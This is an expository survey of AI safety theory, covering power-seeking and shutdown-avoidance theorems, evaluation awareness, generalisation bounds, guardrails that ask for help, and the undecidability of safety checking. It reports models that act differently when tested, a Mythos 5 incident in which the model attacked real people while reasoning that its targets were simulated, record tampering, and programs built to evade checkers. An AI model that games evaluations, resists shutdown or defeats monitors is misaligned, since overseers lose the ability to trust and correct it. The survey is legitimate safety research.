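Real agents are not optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument holds for any agent whose decision rule is retargetable. A rule is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. An agent that always picks the worst outcome is retargetable, and it also goes right in four of the six assignments. An agent that turns left whatever the rewards are is not retargetable. The paper proves that any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable.

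A trained network may learn to pursue something other than the reward function it was trained on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore applies its prediction to learned policies only to the extent that they optimise that reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, model training more directly. They define the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns a goal from this set. They consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove under simplifying assumptions that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

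The fork shows why training might leave this tendency in place. If the agent never reached A, B or C during training, the training rewards do not determine which it prefers. All six orderings remain compatible with its training, and four of them still favour going right.

### Does training sample goals evenly?

Counting goals gives a probability only if one knows how likely training is to produce each goal. Training does not sample goals evenly, because developers choose data and rewards to encourage some goals over others. If training makes an agent prefer A 95% of the time, the agent goes right only 5% of the time, even though four of the six orderings favour going right.

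*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that theorems that assume a lot about an agent's final goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the related objection that humans may seek power because evolution often selected for it, whereas developers can train AI systems not to, which might not be very hard.

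One reply is that developers can reward behaviour only in situations they can produce. Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns the goals that remain possible after training, but which behaviour is likely depends on which of those goals training tends to produce. A network may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

Another reply is that training may favour power-seeking goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a policy with a misaligned long-term goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goal behind its good behaviour. This argument assumes the policy already has such a goal and understands its situation.

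How much the theorems matter may also depend on what an agent has the opportunity to do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that the theorems are more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that could acquire absolute or nearly absolute power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* predicts that systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will, by default, have incentives to seek power. Both claims are about plausible agents, and neither gives the probability that a particular network will seek power. The theorems are a reason not to assume that an agent with an unknown goal will accept shutdown, but without evidence about the goals that training produces, they cannot show how likely the agent is to resist.

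### Separating goals from mistakes

An obvious way to get that evidence is to infer an agent's goals from its actions. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this by looking for a reward function that explains the agent's policy, given a model of the environment. It usually assumes that the agent is close to optimal, but a bounded agent makes mistakes, and an observer has to decide which of its actions are mistakes.

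Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the policy alone cannot settle this. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns reward functions into policies. The planner includes all the agent's biases and limits. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), and several very different pairs produce the same policy:

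- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other action;
- a planner that always chooses the worst action, with the negative of that reward function;
- a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything.

Suppose a chess program gives away its queen and loses. Its goal may have been to win, in which case it made a mistake, or to lose, in which case it played well. It may also have followed a fixed rule without any goal.

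Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as most people would, does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. For any pair (p, R), running p on R generates π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three pairs above consists of π and a few fixed instructions, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. An accurate explanation is likely to be more complex, because it has to describe both the agent's goals and its mistakes.

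Every pair gives the same policy, so this ambiguity does not make the agent unpredictable, but it matters when developers change the agent. If they improve the chess program's planner, the new version might play better or lose faster, depending on which explanation was right. To choose between the explanations, an observer needs further assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, or information about how the agent works.

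### Behaviour during evaluations

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who knows the complete policy, whereas real evaluators see only how a system behaves in a finite number of tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers two systems that behave identically in every situation a test can present but differently elsewhere. Both systems produce each test result with the same probability, so no analysis of the results can distinguish them.

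The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption that two such systems are possible. Santos-Grueiro argues that this assumption is realistic for language models because of evaluation awareness, which the paper defines as behaviour that depends on any signal correlated with being tested. By this definition, an agent can be evaluation-aware without recognising a test or intending to deceive anyone.

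In the paper's example, an agent must cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third follows the safe path when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. All three can pass the tests. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied that it was being evaluated. He trained this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce it, but not how often it arises by accident.

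An agent that cannot tell tests from real use cannot behave differently in them. Santos-Grueiro expresses this as a bound:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)).

Here V is the largest difference, over all sets of actions, between the probability that the agent's action is in the set during tests and the probability that it is in the set during use. Z is what the agent observes, R is whether it is in a test or in use, and I(Z; R) is the information that Z carries about R. If I(Z; R) is zero, the agent's behaviour must be the same in tests and in use.

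A simpler version uses the accuracy of guesses. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and even the best method of telling them apart is right only 55% of the time. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most 10 percentage points. This bound is weak for rare failures, since an agent that never fails in tests could still fail 10% of the time in real use. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, tests would have to be almost perfectly indistinguishable from real use.

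A model that often suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently in real use. Suppose it suspects this in 90% of tests. If it also suspects this in 90% of real cases, the suspicion does not help it tell tests from real use. If it suspects this in only 10% of real cases, it would misbehave in 10% of tests and 90% of real cases if it misbehaved whenever it did not suspect a test.

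It is unclear how much such suspicions change the behaviour of current models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, forum writer cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which the AI company Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The audit found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

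A security incident in July 2026 led to a dispute of this kind. During a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in tests, so repeating the same tests cannot show which is correct. Researchers would need tests that the models cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence from inside the models. Developers can also monitor models in real use, typically by having another model review their actions and written reasoning. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming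 harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Bad behaviour in a test can also be ambiguous, because a model may believe that nobody will be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replications of the incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

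## What does learning theory guarantee about a trained system?

The limits on testing apply to any system, however it was produced. Learning theory also uses the fact that training selected the system for doing well on a known set of examples. Its theorems bound how much worse the system can do on new examples.

### A bound from counting models

Consider a model that gets each example right or wrong, such as a network that decides whether an X-ray shows a tumour. Its training error R̂ is the fraction of the m training examples it gets wrong. Its true error R is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. For a model that someone picked before seeing the examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, gives

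Pr(R ≥ R̂ + ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²).

This does not apply directly to a trained model, because training picks a model for its results on these very examples. If a million people each guess twenty coin tosses, about one of them will get all twenty right by luck. The remedy is to count the candidates. At most 2^K models have a description of K bits, so the probability that even one of them looks better than it is by ε or more is at most 2^K · e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

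R ≤ R̂ + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Suppose a model takes a million bits to describe, there are 100 million training examples and δ is 0.05. Then K ln 2 is about 693,000, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and the square root is about 0.059. A model with a training error of 10% has a true error of at most 15.9%, with 95% confidence. This holds for any training method, provided the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new ones, and the way of describing models is fixed in advance.

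That bound is useful for average accuracy, but it cannot rule out rare failures. Even if the model makes no mistakes in training, the bound still allows it to fail on one new example in 17. Shrinking the square root to one in a million would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ examples. A sharper bound for models with no training errors replaces the square root with (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. It gives 0.7% in this example and would need about 700 billion examples to reach one in a million.

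By comparison, three million failure-free tests on fresh examples would be enough, because the model is fixed before the tests, which removes the K term. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the best bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from held-out test data. A developer who only wants to estimate the error rate is therefore better off holding back some data for testing. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why a model that fits its training data should work on new data.

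### Bounds for large language models

A network with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes about 10¹¹ bits to describe. With 100 million examples, the formula gives an upper bound of 2,000% on the error. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

Most work on larger models uses PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds. They assign each model h a prior probability P(h) before the data is seen, and replace K ln 2 with ln(1/P(h)). If training produces a probability distribution over models, the penalty depends on how far that distribution is from the prior. Giving models with short descriptions a high prior gives the compression bound again, so the practical task is to compress a network without losing much accuracy.

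*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presented the first bounds for language models that were not vacuous, for models of up to just over 800 million parameters. It treated each document as one example. There are far fewer documents than parameters, so the compression had to be severe, and the resulting models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token, a word or part of a word, as an example instead. Tokens in a document are not independent, but a related inequality for sequences allows for that. Using 1.2 trillion tokens and publicly available LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to about two bits each, they obtained these upper bounds:

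| Model | Most likely token is wrong | Right token is not among the 100 most likely |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | 12.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.9% | 14.4% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | 99.7% |

These figures bound an average over the contexts that occur in the data, with the next token resampled each time. They do not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average is still informative because many tokens could follow most contexts. They also found that it closely tracked the performance of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

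The largest model has the weakest bound because its description is longer while the amount of data stays the same. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose training data grow in proportion to their size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The bounds for these models improve with scale because larger models' losses vary less from token to token and rounding their weights raises the loss less. In a typical case, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats. This result, too, is about predicting the next token in contexts from the training data.

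A newer result bounds a model's average success rate on new tasks, which is closer to what users care about. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its guaranteed success rates on new tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries were within 6–11% of the measured rates and 9–51% above the original model's.

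They achieved this by describing only the change that the extra training made to the original model. They first trained a large set of adjustable weights on the tasks, then trained a tiny set to imitate the result. Only the length of the final update's description counts toward the bound's penalty, however long the search for that update took. By the simple formula, keeping the penalty to 0.07 with 450,000 training questions limits the update to about 6,400 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. Other researchers have applied the same idea to other small learned objects. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), for example, derives bounds for optimised prompts.

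The theorem of Zhu and colleagues also covers tasks with several steps, if the number of steps is limited and the environment's behaviour does not change between training and use. In the database tasks, the model could query the database for up to five turns. The original model must be fixed independently of the training questions, which is hard to confirm for a model trained on much of the web. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that such strong compression works for much larger models. A guaranteed average success rate also does not limit what the model does when it fails.

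### When the situations change

All these bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. A small shift, like the difference between tests and real use, can change an average only slightly but remove a guarantee about rare failures. Zhu and colleagues can bound performance on a new distribution only if they have labelled examples from it.

A policy can pass every check on the training distribution and still have learned the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often avoided the obstacles skilfully, ran past the coin and went to the end of the level.

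"Go to the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward in every training level. A compression bound could therefore correctly certify near-perfect performance on levels of that kind for either policy. Greater competence does not solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is valuable, a better model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

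More varied training levels helped in the 2021 experiments, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps to explain how much variety is enough. It compares two training objectives. The usual one is to maximise average reward. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one training level out of a thousand. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training that gets within 0.1% of the optimum can produce such an agent. The other objective is to minimise the largest regret in any level, where regret is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy for that level. An agent that ignores the coin then scores badly however rare the unusual level is.

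The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately achieves the first objective, but not when it approximately achieves the second. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find a policy that met the objective. The protection also depends on the designer including a level where the two goals require different behaviour. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, both policies have zero regret.

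### Which solutions training prefers

If several policies fit the training data equally well, the outcome depends on which of them training tends to find. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, partly explains which one that is. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Around a solution, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

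In a network with two weights and loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is w₁², so that the second weight has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. In general, λ is half the number of weights if the data determine all of them, and each weight left free lowers it. A low λ means that the solution occupies a large volume of weight space, so its weights need little precision.

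The central claim concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights and updates it on n examples. The probability near a solution with average loss L is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) · n^(−λ).

Of two solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. If the other solution has a lower loss, it can become the more probable one as data accumulate. Suppose the first solution has a λ that is lower by 2, and the second has a loss that is lower by 0.001. The first is far more probable after 1,000 examples, but the second overtakes it at about 20,000. A network could therefore switch to a different solution partway through training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, in which a network starts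 to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

However, the formula is a theorem about Bayesian updating, and developers train networks with gradient steps instead. λ is also difficult to measure. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimates it by sampling weights near a trained solution and measuring the average rise in loss. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests sampling methods on networks whose λ can be calculated exactly. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ for networks with only three layers, in cases that an earlier formula did not cover.

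Researchers have taken these measurements on models with billions of parameters. But *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that a change in λ does not by itself show which computation changed, and that a language model has no independently identified mechanism to check the result against. A preference for low λ would also not necessarily favour the intended goal, because "go to the right" may well be simpler than "go to the coin".

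### Regret and the two doors

So far, training has ended before use begins. An agent that goes on learning while it acts can correct a wrong idea about the coin, at the price of some mistakes. The usual measure of that price is its regret over T steps:

Regret(T) = (expected total reward of the best policy) − (expected total reward of the agent).

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. A learning algorithm has a good regret bound if its regret over T steps grows more slowly than T in every environment of some class. If regret is at most √T, for example, the agent loses at most 1,000 units of reward in a million steps, or 0.001 per step. The average loss per step approaches zero as T grows, so the agent eventually does almost as well on average as the best policy.

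No such bound is possible if mistakes can be permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back out. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the other it always receives 0. The good door is on the left in environment A and on the right in environment B, and the agent can't tell which environment it is in before choosing. Any learner therefore goes left with the same probability in both environments, so in at least one of them it chooses the bad door with probability at least 1/2. Its expected regret in that environment over T steps is at least T/2, however much computation it has.

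Waiting does not help. If the agent can earn a reward of 0.5 per step by staying outside, staying there forever avoids the bad door but gives up half the available reward.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describes how earlier theorems avoid it. Many assume the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone periodically returns it to the start. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, an agent behind the bad door has no further regret, because it could not do any better from there. Still others give the agent enough prior knowledge to stay safe, such as a list of the dangerous actions.

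### Asking for help

An agent can also learn whether an action is dangerous without trying it, by asking someone who knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the present situation. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. An ordinary regret bound would be too weak, because even a small average risk makes catastrophe likely over enough steps. They aim for the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the number of steps grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking fraction of them.

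The main assumption is local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one. The difference in risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under this assumption alone, an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment, even if the mentor never would.

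The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. One sufficient condition is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which means that some learner can predict the mentor with at most a fixed number of mistakes, whatever order the situations come in. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the situations are partly random rather than chosen by an adversary.

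In the 2025 paper's algorithm, the agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for a past situation within distance ε in which the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts on its prediction, and also asks occasionally to improve its predictions. Each wrong prediction adds at most Lε to the risk. A longer horizon requires a smaller ε. Plaut and colleagues also extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states, both the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than T.

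Both bounds grow only slightly more slowly than the number of steps T, however. If n numbers describe a situation, both are proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. With n = 10, the average per step falls as T^(−1/22), so after a million steps it is still 53% of its starting value, and cutting it to a tenth would take 10²² steps. The agent also has to observe the full state and measure exactly how far each situation is from earlier ones, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations. The bound compares the agent's performance with the mentor's, so an agent with a reckless mentor can meet it and still cause a disaster.

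### Pessimism about the unknown

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses Bayesian reasoning instead of a measure of similarity. The agent has a countable list of world models, each with a prior probability. At each step it takes the most probable models until their current probabilities add up to at least β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option looks worthless in the worst case.

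The theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a particular kind of disaster. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

the agent never causes event E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here w is the prior probability of the true environment μ. The constant c compares it with the prior of an altered model, which matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the altered model stays among those the agent considers. Causing E then looks worthless in the worst case, and the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is.

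The proof requires the true environment to be on the list, which is the realizability assumption that embedded agents cannot normally meet. The list must also contain the altered model, so recognising E must not take more computation than the models are allowed. The mentor's policy must be on a similar list, and true rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk for one event below 1% requires β to be 0.9999999.

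Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no rate for either. The method is computationally intractable except for very simple classes of models.

### Bayesian bounds on harm

A similar calculation can check the actions that another agent proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm might exceed a threshold. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail uses the theory that predicts the highest probability of harm among those still plausible given the data.

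The paper proves two main bounds on the probability of harm. Both assume a countable set of theories that includes the true one, with a prior probability above zero. One bound also assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed and that no two theories are equivalent. Under these assumptions, the guardrail can pick the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. After some finite number of observations, that theory's estimate of the probability of harm is never below the true probability. The theorem does not give this number, so it does not show when the guardrail becomes reliable.

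The other bound allows observations to depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the kept theories is not too low at any step or for any action.

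Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated ten-lever gambling machine that explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally probable hypotheses about the rewards, so 95% confidence required α to be below about 0.00005. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, and so few when α was close to 1 that the machine often exploded.

The guardrail also needs data about harm, which an agent might tamper with. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If an agent causes harm and falsifies the record, the new data favour the wrong theory, the one that predicts recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering itself as a harm and blocking the first attempt, while both theories are still plausible.

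The bounds hold for exact Bayesian probabilities, which take far too much computation for a realistic set of theories. The authors expect to train a neural network to estimate these probabilities. That network would make errors, and the authors leave open how to correct them and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit them.

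## Which questions about behaviour can no checker always answer?

Learning theory's guarantees depend on where the data come from, while a checker that reads a program and proves how it will behave needs no data. But for many questions about behaviour, no checker gives the right answer for every program, even with the full code and unlimited time.

### The puzzle and the safe

Suppose an AI assistant writes programs, and a checker must approve exactly those that never open a certain safe. Consider a program that tries every possible solution to a puzzle and opens the safe if one works. The checker must approve this program if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so it has to determine whether a solution exists.

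Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any practical test, but certifying that it never opens the safe would require a proof of the conjecture.

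Someone may eventually prove Goldbach's conjecture, so this example alone does not rule out a perfect checker. The general result comes from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. Suppose a procedure H could. Then a program D could take any program's code, use H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and then loop forever if H answers yes or stop if H answers no. When D is given its own code, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

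For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w in isolation and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe exactly when M stops on w. A perfect checker for the safe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used this construction, with harm to humans in place of opening the safe, to conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

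Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about behaviour. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. "Never outputs a forbidden word" is such a property, whereas "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not semantic and is easy to check.

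### What a certificate can confirm

Pérez-Acle considers a weaker requirement, which lets the checker search forever on some programs but demands a certificate for every approval and every refusal. He asks whether certificates could exist for all programs that obey a rule, and whether they could exist for all that break it.

| Rule | Certificates for every violation? | Certificates for every compliant program? |
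|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because the checker can run the program for that long and see the safe open. No equivalent certificate exists for every program that never opens the safe. If one did, we could decide whether any program M stops, which no algorithm can do. We would run M while searching for a certificate that "run M, then open the safe" never opens the safe. Eventually, either M would stop or the search would find a certificate.

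For the rule about secrets, even violations can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if it receives secret A. If it receives secret B, it first searches for a solution to a puzzle and publishes the 0 only if it finds one. If the puzzle has no solution, the report for B stays empty forever and the program leaks the secret. No finite observation can distinguish that empty report from one that is slow to appear. The rule about requests is a liveness property, so no finite run can show a violation, and a program that has answered a million requests might never answer the next one.

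Pérez-Acle proves that the same principle covers every rule about visible behaviour. Certificates can cover all the programs in a category exactly when a finite record of each program's behaviour is enough to place it there and a machine can list all such records. This suggests writing rules like "On this input, the program requests approval before it writes any data", which a checker can confirm because once the program has requested approval, nothing it does later can break the rule.

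A checker can fail to certify a safe program that is not much longer than the checker. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something unsafe if it finds one. A sound checker cannot certify this program, because the program would find the certificate and act unsafely. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

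A related argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers strings that record an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. The paper proves that, for large enough n, a fixed sound proof system cannot prove that any specific string is compliant and has complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search for the first such proof and print the string, so the string would have low complexity, contradicting the proof.

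Hasan infers that no fixed checker can certify every compliant record of high complexity. This does not follow, because the theorem limits proofs that a record is complex, not proofs that it is compliant. If the policy is that the output must be an even number, a checker can certify every compliant record from its last digit, however complex the rest is.

### Time limits and finite machines

A time limit makes all three of Pérez-Acle's rules decidable, if the rule about requests covers only a fixed number of them. A checker can find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. No checker that is always right can always be much faster than this, even if it reads the code instead of running it.

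The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the verdict is "safe", the program opens the safe, and otherwise it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives well before the time limit is therefore wrong, so a checker that is always correct must take roughly the whole limit on this program. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs built this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong.

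Real computers have finite memory, so a checker can in principle always decide whether a program on one of them ever opens the safe. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without opening the safe, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. But Pérez-Acle's theorem implies that an always-correct checker needs a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ for some programs, and 2ᵐ is already about 10⁹⁰ when m is 300.

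These are worst cases, and most programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. No unsafe program in the whole sample passed a test of 128 steps or more, excluding programs whose behaviour he could not establish.

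Longer tests did not help in the same way with secrets. At every test length from 64 steps up, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs wrongly rejected at 1,024 and 4,096 steps. Every one published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

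He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". The simulations do not show how often AI systems would write programs that are hard to check. A capable agent trying to get past a checker would not choose instructions at random, and it could delay a violation by first counting down from a large number.

### Neural networks and transformers

Rice's theorem concerns programs that can run forever. A feed-forward neural network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers, always stops. If its input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs. For a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, that is 2⁶²⁷² inputs, so a practical checker has to use the network's structure.

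Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. If a checker knows which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear and easy to analyse. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and non-zero outputs. According to *Reluplex* (2017), verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case.

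The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can evaluate logical formulas. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the logical "or", and 1 − a is "not". A network can combine such units to compute any logical formula, with extra units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Asking whether the network can ever output 1 is then the same as asking whether any assignment makes the formula true, a standard NP-complete problem. *Reluplex* still proved several properties of trained networks, because a hard worst case does not make every case hard.

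Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add the problem of inputs that vary in length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. Many safety questions take this form, such as whether a filter ever accepts a message that breaks a certain rule.

Whether an idealised transformer with unlimited input length and precision accepts at least one text is undecidable. The proof uses tiling puzzles, where the task is to fill a triangle of some size with tiles so that all neighbours match. No procedure can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists. For each puzzle, a transformer with four layers can read a list of tiles and accept it only if the list describes a correct tiling, so the transformer accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

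Their proof uses hardmax attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Real models normally use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove undecidability for softmax transformers with just two attention layers, again with unlimited precision. Such a transformer can count how often each symbol occurs and check whether the counts solve a polynomial equation. No procedure can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

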